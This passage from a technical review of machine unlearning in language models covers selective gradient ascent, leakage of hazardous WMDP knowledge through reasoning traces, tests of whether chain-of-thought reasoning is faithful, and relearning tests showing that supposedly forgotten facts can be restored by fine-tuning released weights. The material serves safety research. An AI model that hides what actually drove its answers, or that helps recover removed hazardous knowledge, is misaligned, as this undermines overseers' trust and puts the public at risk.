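MAST keeps gradient ascent but applies it to only some of the weights. It considers the 112 weight matrices in the model's attention layers, which control how information moves between positions in the text, and gives each one a score:

$$s=\rho\cdot\log\!\big(1+\|\Delta\|^2\big)\cdot\big(1+|c|\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that RLVR made to the matrix, and $\rho$ is the share of that change outside the matrix's main directions in the base model. The last factor uses $c$, the cosine between $\Delta$ and the gradient of the forget loss. MAST updates the 96 matrices with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

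At the middle learning rate, the model stopped solving eight target problems it had solved before and solved no new ones. A split that lopsided would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time, so the forgetting is probably real. Two repeat runs with different random seeds lost eight and four target problems. The number of retained MATH problems solved fell by one, and the number of GSM8K problems solved rose by two.

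MAST's advantage is clearer at the higher rate, where it removed 17 of the 45 target problems and lowered the retained MATH score by three points. That drop is within the five-point margin, so a developer could remove 17 problems with MAST, compared with three with ordinary ascent.

Leaving most of the network unchanged probably helps more than the scoring formula does. When 96 attention matrices were chosen at random, the model solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems at a similar level of forgetting, compared with 172 for ordinary ascent. Choosing the matrices by rank added only four to eight more. Zhou and colleagues also point out that updating the 64 lowest-ranked matrices barely moves the target score, which fell to 44. But updating only the 32 highest-ranked matrices also left it at 44, so the number of matrices seems to matter as well as their rank.

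On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MAST preserved accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K but lowered it across the competition problems in MATH, not just on the target topics. The number of target problems solved fell from 41 to 32, a loss of 22%, and the number of retained MATH problems solved fell from 74 to 57, a loss of 23%. Ordinary ascent caused similar forgetting on the target but a 38% loss on retained MATH.

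The choice of forget score also matters. Ordinary ascent on the first model made the reference solutions less likely, but it made the short final answers about 2.7 times as likely per token. The model solved half as many target problems as before, yet a score based on the probability of the right answer would have suggested that it had improved.

### When the answer is gone but the working is not

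Unlearning can also aim to remove facts while preserving the model's ability to reason. A large reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Unlearning can remove hazardous content from the answer but leave it in the trace.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. RMU turns a model's activations on the text to be forgotten into noise. The accuracy of the model's final answers on the WMDP questions fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, close to guessing. But a second language model judged that 19.7% of the reasoning traces still leaked, meaning that they gave relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

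RMU trains on documents about the topic, not on the model's own reasoning about it, which may be why the unlearning doesn't carry over to the reasoning traces. Making the model begin with an empty trace left the leak at 18.9%. Penalising words such as "wait", which often introduce another round of thinking, left it at 19.6%.

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, adds two terms to RMU. It has the model write reasoning about pieces of the forget text and turns the activations on that reasoning into noise too. To protect reasoning in general, it also keeps the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to the original model's:

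$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\theta(r)-c\,u\big\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{maths}}\big\|h_\theta(r)-h_0(r)\big\|^2,$$

where $r$ is a reasoning trace and the other symbols are as in RMU, apart from the new weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

They scored traces, answers, reasoning and general knowledge separately. The reasoning score averages AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which are both competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the results for a larger model with 14 billion parameters:

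| Method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU without the mathematics term | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

The three unlearned models score almost the same on WMDP answers and on MMLU, but their reasoning scores range from 16.9% to 63.0%, so early stopping based on MMLU could not have distinguished between them.

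The contrast is even sharper on the 8-billion-parameter model. Without the mathematics term, it scored zero on all three reasoning tests and 45.6% on MMLU, while plain RMU scored 49.5% and 46.0%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing should give about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, which could happen even if its weights still held the skill.

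With the mathematics term, R²MU brought the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning score back to 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before unlearning. But two of the three tests are mathematics, like the term's training data, so they may overstate how well other reasoning survived. The model also kept its score on GPQA, at 40.4%, which is better evidence because those questions are about science.

### Later tests of R²MU

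Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had much worse results with the method in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, where they tested it on models that handle images as well as text. They built a benchmark from profiles of invented people and celebrities, with questions about each person and reasoning that leads to the answer.

*Reasoning capability retention* scores the model's reasoning traces on questions it should still answer. A judge model checks each trace three times for whether the logic holds, the evidence supports every claim and the conclusion follows. A trace is valid if at least two of the three verdicts are favourable, and the score is the share of valid traces. A separate leakage measure covers forgotten facts that appear in a trace, including indirect mentions. If the model should forget that someone lives in Japan, a trace that places them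 in Tokyo is a leak.

Li and colleagues report that R²MU severely damaged reasoning on this measure and often left the model repeating words like "wait". Yet in one of their models, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on retained multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.8%. The model would have passed a check that allowed a two-point drop on those questions. Accuracy on the forget set also fell only slightly, from 60.7% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues had to adapt R²MU to images, which may have caused some of these problems.

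Their gradient-ascent baseline is a more direct test of the stopping rule. To prevent collapse, they stopped it early based on perplexity on the retain set. Gradient-based methods still lowered the reasoning score on every part of the benchmark. Monitoring perplexity was not enough to protect reasoning here, though they do not say how large a rise they allowed, and a stricter limit might have helped.

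Li and colleagues' alternative, R-MUSE, shifts the model's activations as it answers and leaves the weights unchanged. It compares step-by-step solutions with direct answers to find the directions in activation space that carry reasoning, then removes those directions from the shift. On Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, forget-set accuracy fell to 32.5% while retained accuracy stayed at 54.0%. Without this protection for reasoning, retained accuracy dropped to 34.0%. Because the weights don't change, there is no training run to stop, and the forgotten content is still in the model.

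The problem also occurs in text models. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to the text model that Wang and colleagues had used, after fine-tuning it on a version of TOFU with written reasoning. Between 95% and 100% of the replies to forgotten questions were incoherent. Early stopping would not detect those replies, because it checks only retained tasks. It could have detected the fall in general performance, from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585, on questions about other authors and world facts.

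Wang and colleagues' good results and these poor ones may both be right, because the mathematics term preserves activations on mathematics solutions, and biographies and pictures call for different reasoning. The result also depends heavily on tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 lifted the MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%.

### Which reasoning tests should a stop use?

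Adding a mathematics test is not enough. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of reasoning after each of two unlearning experiments on the same 8-billion-parameter model. One removed responses to harmful requests, and the other removed 5% of the TOFU authors. BBH (Big-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult tasks, including logic puzzles and multi-step arithmetic.

| Model | MATH-500 | BBH | GPQA |
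|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 52% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent on harmful requests | 48% | 22% | 22% |
| Gradient difference on harmful requests | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| Gradient ascent on TOFU authors | 42% | 46% | 36% |

A model unlearned with gradient difference on harmful requests would pass a check that allowed a four-point drop on MATH-500, even though it lost more than half of its BBH score. Checking MMLU would have helped little, since that score fell only from 55% to 51%. When the forget set was TOFU's fictitious authors, the math score fell most and the BBH score much less. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of reasoning a forget set will damage, so the retained tasks need to cover several kinds, each with its own limit on the drop.

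The original model scores 55% on MATH-500 here and 86% in Wang and colleagues' paper. A shorter limit on reply length could produce this gap, because reasoning models need long replies to work through problems, so the limit is another test condition to keep fixed throughout the run.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, use reasoning tests to measure both forgetting and retained capability. To check that facts are gone, they ask for each one directly and through six forms of inference. For example, a model that no longer outputs a person's country of citizenship might still output the continent that country is in. To measure retained reasoning, they report the unlearned model's BBH score as a percentage of the original model's.

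On Llama 3.1 8B, the PALU method kept only 49.9% of the original BBH score. Many BBH tasks are multiple choice, so a model could keep part of its score by guessing, and the real loss may be greater than half. RMU kept 99.2% but forgot poorly. Qian and colleagues report 93.0% forgetting for PALU, which is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by question type, where its best result on this model is 80.6%. The loss of reasoning is clear either way, and a rule that stopped unlearning when the BBH score dropped would have caught it with almost any margin.

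The choice of questions used to test forgetting affects whether a checkpoint looks worth keeping. Subtracting a task vector (the weight change produced by training on the forget set) removed 59.0% of the same model's accuracy on direct questions, but only 27.6% on questions that required it to reason backwards from a false consequence. With some methods, accuracy on certain indirect questions rose after unlearning. A developer who tests only direct questions could therefore accept damage to retained reasoning in return for less forgetting than the score suggests.

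Yan and colleagues choose among checkpoints with a combined score instead of a margin. The score is the harmonic mean of a forget score $F$ and a retain score $R$, which is $2FR/(F+R)$. It penalises a very low value of either, but a high forget score can still offset a loss of retained capability. For example, a checkpoint with $F=0.90$ and $R=0.60$ scores 0.72, while one with $F=0.60$ and $R=0.85$ scores 0.70. A developer who wants to cap the damage needs to set a separate limit on $R$ first, and can then use the combined score to choose among the checkpoints that pass.

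Many reasoning tests have too few problems to show that a drop is within a tight margin. In the MAST experiment, the retained MATH score fell by half a point, but with 200 problems the 95% interval runs from a four-point gain to a five-point loss. Judging by the width of that interval, it would take about 1,300 problems to show that a half-point drop was within a two-point margin. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three points.

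Long solutions make tests of that size slow to run at every checkpoint. Between those tests, the developer can catch the worst failures with less compute by counting how many replies to retained questions finish their reasoning and reach an answer. Yan and colleagues use automatic checks of this kind on replies to forgotten questions, rejecting any reply that doesn't finish its reasoning, repeats itself heavily or contains gibberish. The same checks would work on retained questions, and they don't need a judge model. They would catch a model that repeats "wait" forever, but not one that writes fluent solutions with wrong arithmetic, so the developer still has to score the answers before accepting a checkpoint.

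## Can unlearning reveal what a model's reasoning depends on?

Unlearning can also serve as an experiment, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. A researcher asks a model a question, removes one piece of content from the model, and asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model was probably using that content.

If the rest of the model is intact, a changed answer after unlearning is evidence that the answer depended on the removed content. Otherwise the change may come from damage elsewhere in the model, which also affects answers that never depended on that content. Developers who unlearn for privacy or safety check retained tasks to limit the harm, while researchers who use unlearning as an ablation need the retained score to tell whether their result is valid.

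### Removing one written step at a time

A model can reach an answer and then write a justification for it, so its written reasoning, or chain of thought, may not be what produced the answer. A chain is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One common test inserts a mistake into a written step and checks whether the answer changes, but the model may ignore the mistake and use the correct fact stored in its weights.

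Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the weights instead. Their method, FUR, works like this:

1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and software splits it into sentences.
2. Five iterations of NPO with a KL penalty unlearn one sentence, using four sentences from other chains as the retain set.
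3. The changed model answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. The process starts again from the original model with the next sentence.

The chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. The test only covers questions that the original model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. Tutek and colleagues ran it on four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four question sets: two on school science, one on sports, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps. They avoided arithmetic because facts are easier to unlearn.

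Two controls check each intervention. *Efficacy* measures how much less likely the model has become to write the sentence $r$ after the question and the earlier steps:

$$E=\frac{p_0(r)-p_\theta(r)}{p_0(r)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the length-normalised probabilities before and after unlearning. *Specificity* is the share of 20 held-out questions from the same set on which the model's answer $y_k$ stays the same:

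$$S=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\mathbb{1}\big[y_k^{\text{before}}=y_k^{\text{after}}\big].$$

Tutek and colleagues also ran MMLU on the models produced from ten chains in each combination of model and question set. For LLaMA-3-8B on the science set ARC-Challenge, efficacy was 43.2% and specificity 98.3%, and the MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. Unlearning changed the answer on 39.6% of questions, while inserting mistakes into the text changed it on only 16.2%.

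An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the written step may have played no part in producing it. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness.

It is also unclear how strong an efficacy of 43.2% is. The printed formula for $p$ multiplies the token probabilities and divides by the number of tokens, but the division cancels out in $E$. On that reading, each token in a 20-token sentence became about 3% less likely on average. If $p$ is instead a geometric mean, each token became 43% less likely on average, and the whole sentence became tens of thousands of times less likely. On both readings, efficacy measures the probability of only one wording of the fact.

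### What 20 questions can show

There are 20 held-out questions, so each counts for five percentage points of specificity, and an average of 98.3% means that about one answer changed for every three sentences unlearned. The average covers many unlearned sentences but always uses the same 20 questions, so a different 20 could give a different figure. It also covers all five iterations, including early ones when the model has barely changed, so the final models may have somewhat lower specificity than the average.

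Specificity is still a useful estimate of how often unlearning a sentence changes an unrelated answer. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning a sentence changed an unrelated answer 1.7% of the time and the answer to the sentence's own question 19.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the effect is specific.

The headline figure of 39.6% is less suitable for this comparison because a chain has about eight sentences, so its answer gets about eight chances to change. If each chance carried an independent 1.7% risk of accidental change, about 13% of answers would change by accident. On StrategyQA, where specificity was 95.7%, the same calculation gives about 31%, and the reported share of changed answers was 30.7%. These estimates overstate how many answers change by accident, since accidental changes probably fall repeatedly on the same few questions whose answers change easily. Per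 sentence, the StrategyQA result still looks specific, with answers changing 14.3% of the time against an accidental rate of 4.3%.

The held-out questions are not close matches, though. Unlearning any sentence about glaciers could disturb every answer about glaciers, whether or not the model used that sentence. A matched control would unlearn a true sentence about glaciers that has no bearing on the question. Specificity can also be too strict, because some held-out questions need the unlearned fact. Tutek and colleagues noticed this especially with the sports questions.

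### Choosing the strength

FUR uses efficacy, specificity and MMLU as controls but does not stop early based on any of them, so every sentence gets five iterations. Specificity does limit the choice of learning rate. According to an appendix, Tutek and colleagues tried several rates on 30 questions from each set and kept the one with the highest efficacy whose specificity rounded to at least 95%, which allows an average of one changed answer in 20. They did not use the share of changed answers on the target questions to pick the rate, which avoids tuning the experiment towards the result they hoped for. Because the limit applies to an average, specificity in individual runs can fall below 95%.

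The appendix shows what happens without that limit. These are four of the rates tried for LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Target answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.00001 (meets the rule) | 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |

At the highest rate, nearly every chain would count as faithful. But the model then keeps its original answer on only 59.5% of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would match about half.

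Tutek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of changed answers, which they interpret as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. The correlation is equally consistent with growing damage, because the data come from runs at different learning rates, and a higher rate increases efficacy, damage and changed answers together.

In the appendix's figures, changed answers also correlate with lost specificity, at about 0.77. In the 16 main results, where each combination of model and question set has a single learning rate, the correlation between efficacy and changed answers is only about 0.08. Differences between the models could be obscuring a relationship in these results, but varying the learning rate clearly contributed a lot to the 0.935 correlation.

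Runs where more answers change while specificity holds steady are better evidence, because general damage can't easily explain them. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, raising the rate from 0.000005 to 0.00003 increased the share of changed answers from 10.0% to 76.7%, while specificity went from 97.0% to 97.4%. At 0.0001 the share reached 96.7%, but specificity fell to 81.2%, so the last 20-point increase is much harder to interpret.

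### Losing the ability to explain

In earlier versions of the experiment, unlearning a step often left the model unable to put reasoning into words. Tutek and colleagues therefore limited the unlearning to content words, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. Specificity and MMLU could easily miss this kind of damage because they only check the model's answer letter.

A separate check did require the models to write out their reasoning. It used cases where, after unlearning, the model switched to the same new answer with and without written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini compared the reasoning from before and after unlearning and judged that the two supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Since the final answer had changed in all these cases, a model that could still argue for its answer should score highly. The result is better evidence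 that the models could still write coherent reasoning than that they had relied on the unlearned step.

### Chains that don't mention a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used FUR to re-examine a popular test of faithfulness. The test adds a hint to the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A without saying in its chain of thought that the hint influenced it, the test labels the chain unfaithful.

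Many of those chains count as faithful under FUR. With the professor hint, unlearning a step changed the answer for 32 of 34 usable chains from Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA, the other science set. But the results varied a lot between models. For Gemma-3-4B, the answer changed for 239 of 711 usable chains on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and for none of 83 on StrategyQA. Some samples were small. LLaMA-3-8B had 318 flagged chains on ARC-Easy, but only 28 were usable, largely because many of its chains were empty or degenerate.

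Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a chain can leave out the hint and still describe part of the model's reasoning. That is reasonable, but FUR is a lenient test, since one influential sentence is enough for the whole chain to pass. A chain that passes can still mislead its reader if it omits the reason the model switched answers.

The controls are also weaker here. Zaman and Srivastava chose Gemma's learning rate on questions without hints, using the same 95% rule. When they added hints, Gemma's specificity on ARC-Easy fell to between 92.5% and 93.7%, below the limit. Hinted answers may also be unusually easy to change, because the model had preferred a different answer before it saw the hint. Unlearning an unrelated sentence and then asking the same hinted question would show how much this matters.

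Their learning-rate search shows even more clearly than the original one the danger of judging faithfulness by changed answers alone. At the highest rate, Gemma changed its answer on 100% of the ARC-Easy questions, and its specificity was 30.8%. By changed answers alone, the reasoning of this nearly ruined model would be rated the most faithful.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, replace the pass-or-fail result with the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer, so a long chain no longer benefits from having more chances to pass. They also train models to prefer chains that score highly. In 47 of 55 comparisons, this training improved scores on tests that edit or compare the text. But a model's score could also rise because the model has become easier to disturb, so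 a developer who trains on this measure needs to repeat the specificity check on the trained model.

### Deleting a theorem and asking for it back

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a more ambitious experiment to test whether a model can discover a result or only recall it. The researcher picks a theorem $T$ and unlearns its *forget-closure*, which consists of its statements and proofs, paraphrases, the lemmas (smaller results) that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. The model must then derive $T$ again from a set of permitted axioms and tools. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, determines whether it succeeded.

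Yang suggests a similar trial with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to find a word in a text. Hidden tests would check the program the model writes. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

If the model derives the theorem, the main worry is that some of the deleted material survived, and Yang proposes several checks for that. If it fails, unlearning may have damaged its ability to reason. Yang's check for such damage is accuracy on unrelated benchmarks such as part of MMLU, but gradient ascent has halved a model's score on competition mathematics while barely changing its MMLU score.

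A better check would use another theorem of similar difficulty as a control. Suppose the original model proves the target in 80% of attempts and the control in 78%. After unlearning, it proves the target in 5%. If it still proves the control in 76% of attempts, it probably can't derive the target. If it proves the control in only 20%, the model is damaged and the trial provides little evidence about discovery. The control also has to be new to the model, because a model that has lost the ability to derive proofs might still recite one it has memorised.

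### Why the lemmas are a problem

Lemmas usually support more than one theorem, so removing those behind $T$ can lower the score on the control even if the model reasons as well as before. A control that shares no lemmas with $T$ avoids this, but it will probably come from a different part of mathematics and need different skills. One solution is to put the deleted lemmas in the prompt when testing the control. If the model can then prove the control theorem, it can still reason and is missing only the lemmas.

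The closure also needs a boundary, because the axioms themselves entail $T$. Unlearning everything that entails $T$ would remove them too and leave nothing to derive $T$ from. Yang keeps the permitted axioms out of the closure, but someone still has to decide which intermediate results to delete. Deleting more of them makes the task harder but risks damaging more of the model.

Experiments with simpler facts show how large that risk can be. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts. A model that forgets that Wyatt is Camila's child can still work it out if it knows that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. If $K$ is everything the model knew, $U$ what it has lost and $\Omega$ everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules $\mathcal{R}$, *deep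 unlearning* of a fact $k$ requires

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\mathcal{R}).$$

The four unlearning methods tested could remove a single fact without much damage. But when the aim was to make that fact impossible to deduce, they either left too much of the supporting knowledge in place or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. A theorem in a real model probably has many more connections than a family relationship in an invented dataset.

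Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit the damage by deleting only enough to break every path to the target. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that support the target, then chooses the set $C$ with the lowest total cost that includes at least one fact from each chain:

$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. If a chain contains one fact held with 90% confidence and another with 70%, the method would normally delete the second, unless the first also breaks other chains. Wang and colleagues report that this preserves more of the model's abilities than deleting all the supporting facts. For Yang's experiment, a smaller cut would make damage less likely, but a chain that the search misses would let the model reconstruct the theorem from memory.

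### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested a version of the proposal on 20 algorithms, including KMP. They used reinforcement learning to stop three models from recalling each algorithm, without trying to remove a full closure, and then gave the models programming problems that require the algorithm. Without hints, there were 9 algorithms that no model recovered.

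The problems also came with hints. A step-by-step hint describes the whole method, so a model that still fails probably has some other problem than not having thought of the idea. These four cases also include scores on the AIME25 mathematics problems, where the original Qwen model scored 81.3% and the original Gemma model 82.2%:

| Model and algorithm | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint | AIME25 after unlearning |
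|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Moore vote | 96.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, KMP | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B, KMP | 89.1% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Hungarian algorithm | 82.0% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 53.3% |

All four models score zero without a hint. For the Moore vote algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list, Qwen's general ability looks almost intact, and the model can implement the method perfectly when given it. For the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest cost, Gemma lost 29 points on AIME25 and usually failed even with full instructions, while the original model succeeded 78.9% of the time with the same hint. Gemma's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether it could have invented the algorithm.

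The hints don't fully settle the question, because following instructions is a different skill from finding an idea. The AIME25 scores may also overstate the models' ability, since the retain set contained mathematics and code.

A more direct problem is that the training could have taught the model to avoid deriving the algorithm, which the later test requires. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a reply only when it revealed nothing about the algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, the grading instructions denied the reward to a reply that gave the core method, even if it was "presented as a fresh derivation". Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training only on conceptual questions, not programming problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 55.5% of attempts, so any such avoidance was far from complete.

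They treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent the algorithm, because leftover knowledge can only help. But damage and learned avoidance push the rate down, so the true ability could be higher. The results also come from three fairly small models, with one unlearning run for each algorithm. The most convincing evidence that a model could use an idea but did not find it comes from cases where a hint restores performance and the AIME25 score barely falls.

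## Is what was forgotten inside the margin gone from the weights?

A model can stop giving an answer and still hold it in its weights. The stopping rule can't detect this because it uses only scores on the retained tasks, and a low forget score can't rule it out. The problem matters most when other people can train the model further, for example because the developer has published the weights. That training might restore the hidden content, deliberately or by accident.

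A *relearning test* checks for hidden content by briefly retraining a copy of the unlearned model. The obvious version retrains on the forgotten material and measures how quickly the score recovers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) objects that this version has no reliable baseline. If a model gets a fact right again after a few training steps, it may have recovered the fact or learned it again.

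### Retrain on some facts, test on others

Their solution works like this:

1. Collect facts that give no clue to one another, and unlearn all of them.
2. Split them at random into a training group and a test group.
3. Retrain a copy of the unlearned model on the training group.
4. Question it about the test group.

Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. So if retraining a model on dates like Pac-Man's also restores the date for Juan Carlos, that date must still have been in the weights. Retraining can undo a general tendency to get dates wrong, but the model can't learn a specific date from retraining data that doesn't include it.

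Deeb and Roger also define removal precisely. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed the answer completely, the final weights would look the same, apart from the randomness of training, in a world where the answer was 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means

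$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer.

The test can show that information is present, but it can't show that it is absent. Suppose each question has four equally likely options and the retrained model gets 62% of the test group right. By Fano's inequality, which links accuracy to information, the weights hold on average at least

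$$2-H(0.62)-0.38\log_2 3\approx 0.44\text{ bits}$$

per answer, out of a possible 2. Here $H(0.62)\approx0.96$ is the entropy of a 62–38 split. If the model scores 25%, the lower bound is zero, but the true amount could be higher because a different way of retraining might recover more. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Restoring some facts would then do nothing for the others.

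### What came back

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- *Years* contains the dates of major events in the 20th century.
- *MMLU* uses the exam's subjects, sorted into ten groups that share little information. The model had to forget five groups and keep the other five.
- *WMDP-Deduped* contains 785 of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, chosen to leave out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
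- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented people with random birth years. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning before it could forget them.

Each test group had 157 questions, and each training group had 628. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on all the wrong options for each question.

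Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method and, for their main results, considered runs that lowered retained accuracy by at most 5% of its original value. So they used the margin to choose a strength, and it did not halt a run. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{test-group accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test-group accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

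The recovery rate for the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. The Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU also regained most of its lost accuracy.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much the unlearned model recovers, because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 62%. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. Measured above guessing, the unlearned model has still recovered 81% of the original's accuracy.

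Deeb and Roger tested whether the margin was too tight for the methods to remove anything by allowing drops of 10%, 30% and 100%. When they made RMU strong enough on the Years set to push retained accuracy down to 25%, the model was too damaged to answer ordinary questions, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Retraining often recovered the dates even without the term that protects retained abilities. With these methods, a wider margin therefore allowed much more damage but didn't remove much more of the knowledge.

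The birthdays were an exception, because recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, as seems likely after fine-tuning, a recovery rate of 35% is about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset learned through fine-tuning, but models also learn TOFU's invented authors that way, so good results on TOFU may be weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

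They also tried the test on a model that they knew still held the facts. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the network, froze that half, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Other birthdays served as the retain set, so the second half had to suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that the test can detect facts that have been suppressed fairly selectively.

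Retraining a model on part of what it forgot and testing it on the rest doesn't work for skills. Practice on some coding problems helps with others, so a developer can't split the skill into independent training and test groups. If a model regains its geometry score after retraining on geometry, the developer can't tell how much of the skill had survived unlearning.

### Forgetting before and after a 0.1% rise in loss

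Sondej and Yang think Deeb and Roger allowed far too much damage. Their 2025 paper introduces an unlearning method called *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) and uses it to study when forgetting lasts. They ran unlearning 50 times on Llama 3.1 8B, using the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. In each run, they recorded accuracy when the retained loss passed 100.1% of its starting value, then continued unlearning. Afterwards, they retrained every model in the same way on different facts from the same subject.

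Forgetting that happened before the loss passed the threshold survived retraining, but retraining usually reversed forgetting that happened afterward. In a hypothetical example, accuracy starts at 60%, falls to 45% by the time the loss passes the threshold, and ends at 30%. Retraining would raise it to 45% at most, so stopping at the threshold would lose 15 points of apparent forgetting but no lasting forgetting.

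If this holds generally, a strict margin protects the model's other abilities and also separates lasting forgetting from forgetting that a little training can undo.

The evidence for such a general rule is thin, though. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one dataset. Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value at which the pattern held in these runs, so it needs testing on new ones.

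The claim is also hard to test on ordinary methods. When Sondej and Yang stopped gradient difference and Circuit Breakers at 100.1%, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so there was almost no early forgetting whose survival they could check. (Circuit Breakers pushes the model's activations on forget text away from their original directions.)

Forgetting before the threshold always happened earlier in the run than forgetting after it, so it might last longer for some reason unrelated to damage to retained capabilities. Accuracy may also have already fallen to the level of guessing, in which case later unlearning could not show up in it. In reply to a version of this objection, Sondej and Yang argue that the model was still unlearning because the probability of generating the forgotten answers kept falling.

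They describe Deeb and Roger's margin as a 5% rise in retained loss, but it was a 5% fall in retained accuracy. In a later experiment by Xiao and colleagues, one method lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 61.8%, a relative fall of about 5%, and raised WikiText loss by 13.2%. If that is typical, the accuracy margin allowed more damage than a 5% loss margin would have, so the mistake doesn't weaken the explanation that Deeb and Roger's models had gone far past the threshold.

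### Damage that retraining can repair

Sondej and Yang's explanation is that ordinary unlearning mostly damages representations that many facts share. In the capitals example, unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by disrupting how the model handles sentences about capitals in general. The fact can remain stored even though the model can no longer use it. Retraining on other facts about capitals would repair the shared representations and bring back "Paris" too.

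The same could happen with biology. An unlearning run might disrupt general concepts such as infection or protein structure, and the model would then fail on the hazardous facts that depend on them. Any later training on biology would use those concepts and help restore them.

CIR tries to leave the shared representations alone. During training, the update to a weight matrix is a sum over tokens,

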